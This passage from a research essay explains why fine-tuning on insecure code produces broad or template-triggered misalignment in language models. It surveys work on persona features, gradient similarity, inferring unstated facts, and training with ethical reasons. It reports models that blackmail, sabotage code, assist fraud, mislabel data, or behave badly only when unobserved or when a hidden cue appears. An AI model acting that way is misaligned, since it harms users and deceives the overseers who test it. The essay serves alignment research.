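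Adding 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code did not remove the template's effect. With inoculation prompting, both harmless instructions in a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment. Training on answers the model had generated itself and including written reasoning each tended to reduce this problem, but neither eliminated it.

### A shift toward another character

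Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writers and fictional characters. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent these personas, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they make such answers more likely. A persona affects answers on every subject, so the change extends beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

A simple calculation also explains the security-course control. Suppose a model treats its answers as written by either a careful author or a reckless one, and assigns the reckless author a probability of 0.01. It assigns insecure code a probability of 50 percent if the author is reckless and 2 percent if the author is careful. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of the reckless author by 25, and after three such answers the probability is 0.994. If a teacher requests insecure code for a course, both authors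 are about equally likely to provide it, so an insecure answer barely changes the odds. Increasing the weight of the reckless author would similarly lower the training loss, although gradient descent does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

Wang and colleagues looked for such personas by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's internal vectors caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. The feature became more active even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, though the models still passed the behavioral tests.

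In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the reverse change, in which some features become less active after fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most was normally strongest at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to weaken the usual assistant persona as well as strengthen malicious ones.

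Nadaf looked for persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the internal vectors came from the description. Nadaf found directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects, then removed or added them.

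| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that directions already present in the model can cause broad misalignment. The evidence that misalignment depends specifically on them is weaker. Removing them during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked bad behavior in general. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. All these measurements come from one model.

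### Neighbors under a learned similarity

A kernel account can explain the same behavior if the model's similarity measure places insecure code and malicious advice close together. For example, suppose a linear model has two fixed features, one for code and one shared by all conversations with an assistant. A coding request is (1, 1), an ordinary question is (0, 1), and an ordinary question in a code template is (0.5, 1). The log-odds of a bad answer start at −5. Fine-tuning on insecure code raises them by 8 for coding requests, with the smallest change in the weights that achieves this. The developer may also add ordinary conversations that keep the log-odds for ordinary questions at −5.

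| Input | Probability of a bad answer before training | After insecure code | After insecure code and ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding request | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary question | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary question in a code template | 0.007 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Training on insecure code alone changes both weights by 4, so the effect spreads to ordinary questions. Adding the conversations confines the whole change to the code feature, so misalignment appears only with code cues. The similarity measure stays fixed throughout, so neither broad nor conditional misalignment is enough to show that fine-tuning created a new abstraction.

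The one-step fine-tuning formula suggests testing whether real models had the necessary similarity before fine-tuning. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers from misaligned models. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, where chance is 0.5.

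| Model | Before insecure-code training | After insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

A kernel taken from either model before fine-tuning would thus have shown little or no sign that insecure code was worse than secure code. The similarity became clear in Mistral only after training. Part of the increase may come from changes in the model's remaining errors, since loss gradients depend on those errors as well as on the model's features. The comparison also covered only the last four layers. When Reddy and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Qwen model with harmful answers from Mistral, the score was 0.247, so secure code was usually the closer match. This result is hard to explain if all harmful answers share one direction in Qwen's gradients.

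Nadaf found a weak signal before the full fine-tuning by comparing the same insecure code with and without the educational request. Without the request, the first training step pushed the model about 7 percent harder toward misaligned answers. But ordinary chat text pushed the model in that direction more strongly than insecure code did. After the full fine-tuning, the judge rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers as misaligned for models trained on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the educational version, so the original contrast did not reappear.

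Similarity before fine-tuning may better predict which questions get different answers afterward. Zhang and colleagues compared internal representations of the training prompts and test questions. Those that overlapped more before fine-tuning also tended to shift in more similar directions during it. The test questions' representations from before fine-tuning could alone predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in their later alignment scores.

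The kernel and persona accounts can therefore both be true of the finished model. If a persona direction strongly affects both kinds of answer, their gradients will probably be similar. But the evidence rules out, at least for these models, that a gradient similarity fixed before fine-tuning fully explains the special effect of insecure code. I think pretraining most likely supplied the personas, and fine-tuning strengthened their connection to the training task.

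Researchers can use gradient scores without settling this question. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores identified examples that raised or lowered misalignment when models were trained on them. The most influential examples differed between models. Filtering by influence score worked better than filtering by ratings of how wrong and assertive each example was. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that some examples within one harmful dataset had larger effects than others.

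Reddy and colleagues applied gradient similarity to Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20 percent most similar to known unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of a jailbreak attack fell from 47.7 to 37 percent for Qwen, from 38 to 30 percent for Llama and from 48 to 41 percent for Olmo. Removing 40 percent instead eliminated the benefit in Llama. Removing 20 percent based on a language model's judgment of the content made little difference. The gradients came from a small model without insecure-code training, so similarity in an ordinary model can identify some harmful training effects.

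### Rules that no training example states

Models can also infer a fact from many examples, none of which states it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. When asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in or what people ate there, the fine-tuned models gave the correct answer far more often than they gave that same answer for the other invented names.

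The training data included only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so a model could not copy the answer for a nearby city. One distance narrows the possible locations to a circle on the globe, two usually narrow them to two points, and a third usually identifies the correct one. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the models could not match them exactly to statements from pretraining.

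In other tasks, models described a function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs, calculated its inverse, or estimated the bias of a coin from individual flips. The models did not succeed reliably, and they failed to learn some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted.

GPT-3.5 performed worse when the examples were in the prompt, even with 200 of them. The researchers therefore doubt that the fine-tuned models worked out the city while answering by recalling individual examples. More likely, the models learned during fine-tuning which city the name stood for.

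A learned similarity also fits this result. Training may place the representation of "City 50337" close to that of "Paris", which would let the model apply information it learned about Paris to the new name. Modular addition is similar, because training has to find each arbitrary symbol's place on a circle. In both tasks, the useful neighbors exist only after the model has combined information from many examples.

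### Demonstrations and reasons

Developers want the same kind of generalization from good examples, but an example rarely determines the principle behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that people can prefer the same answer for unrelated or even conflicting reasons. If an AI system declines to sabotage a competitor in every training example, developers may intend it to learn that sabotage is dishonest, but the examples may fit equally well with avoiding sabotage because someone would notice. A system that learned the second reason might sabotage a competitor when it expects no one to notice.

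In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training demonstrations that included reasons with ones that did not. Their tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Some training examples resembled these tests, while in others a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice.

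| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger version with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with more reasoning, the researchers added instructions about ethics during generation and removed those instructions before training. The reasoning was part of the visible answer. The improvement was not simply due to having more examples, since results were similar for the datasets they rechecked with a limit of 8,000 conversations each.

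These datasets differ in more than the reasons they include. The added instructions also encouraged honesty, transparency and deference to human decisions, so the answers may have demonstrated better conduct as well as explaining it. In the advice data, Claude rewrote the final answer of each conversation to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how the model should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, so an ethical topic alone was not enough to produce the low rate.

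Training on the advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader set of alignment tests, better than either size of the dataset that resembled the original tests. This comparison is especially useful because giving advice in a chat is so different from acting with tools. Kutasov and colleagues also describe Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they trained on situations like those in the original tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two production models also differ in other ways.

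In another experiment, a model learned the constitution from ordinary documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. A large dataset of this kind reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not designed around blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The persona account is one possible explanation, since the stories describe a whole character instead of one type of decision. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, so its safety training seems to have been partly tied to that character. But Kutasov and colleagues do not know which parts of the stories matter, and all these results come from one company's models and tests.

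### Choosing what to train on and where to test

Under the kernel account, developers should cover more cases, especially settings that the model represents differently from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues did this by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmful chat requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the agent tests improved somewhat faster. Under the abstraction account, developers should teach the reason for a behavior and test the behavior where the examples offer little guidance. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations and principles worked best together.

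Tests far from the training data lose their value once a developer trains on similar situations, because a low rate of misbehavior may then hold only in those situations. New tests also still find problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers.

Tests on topics far from the fine-tuning data can still miss a behavior that depends on a cue from training. After training on data that was 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o passed the usual questions and showed the problem only when the Python template was used. A developer therefore also needs to ask unrelated questions in the format, vocabulary and setting of the fine-tuning examples.
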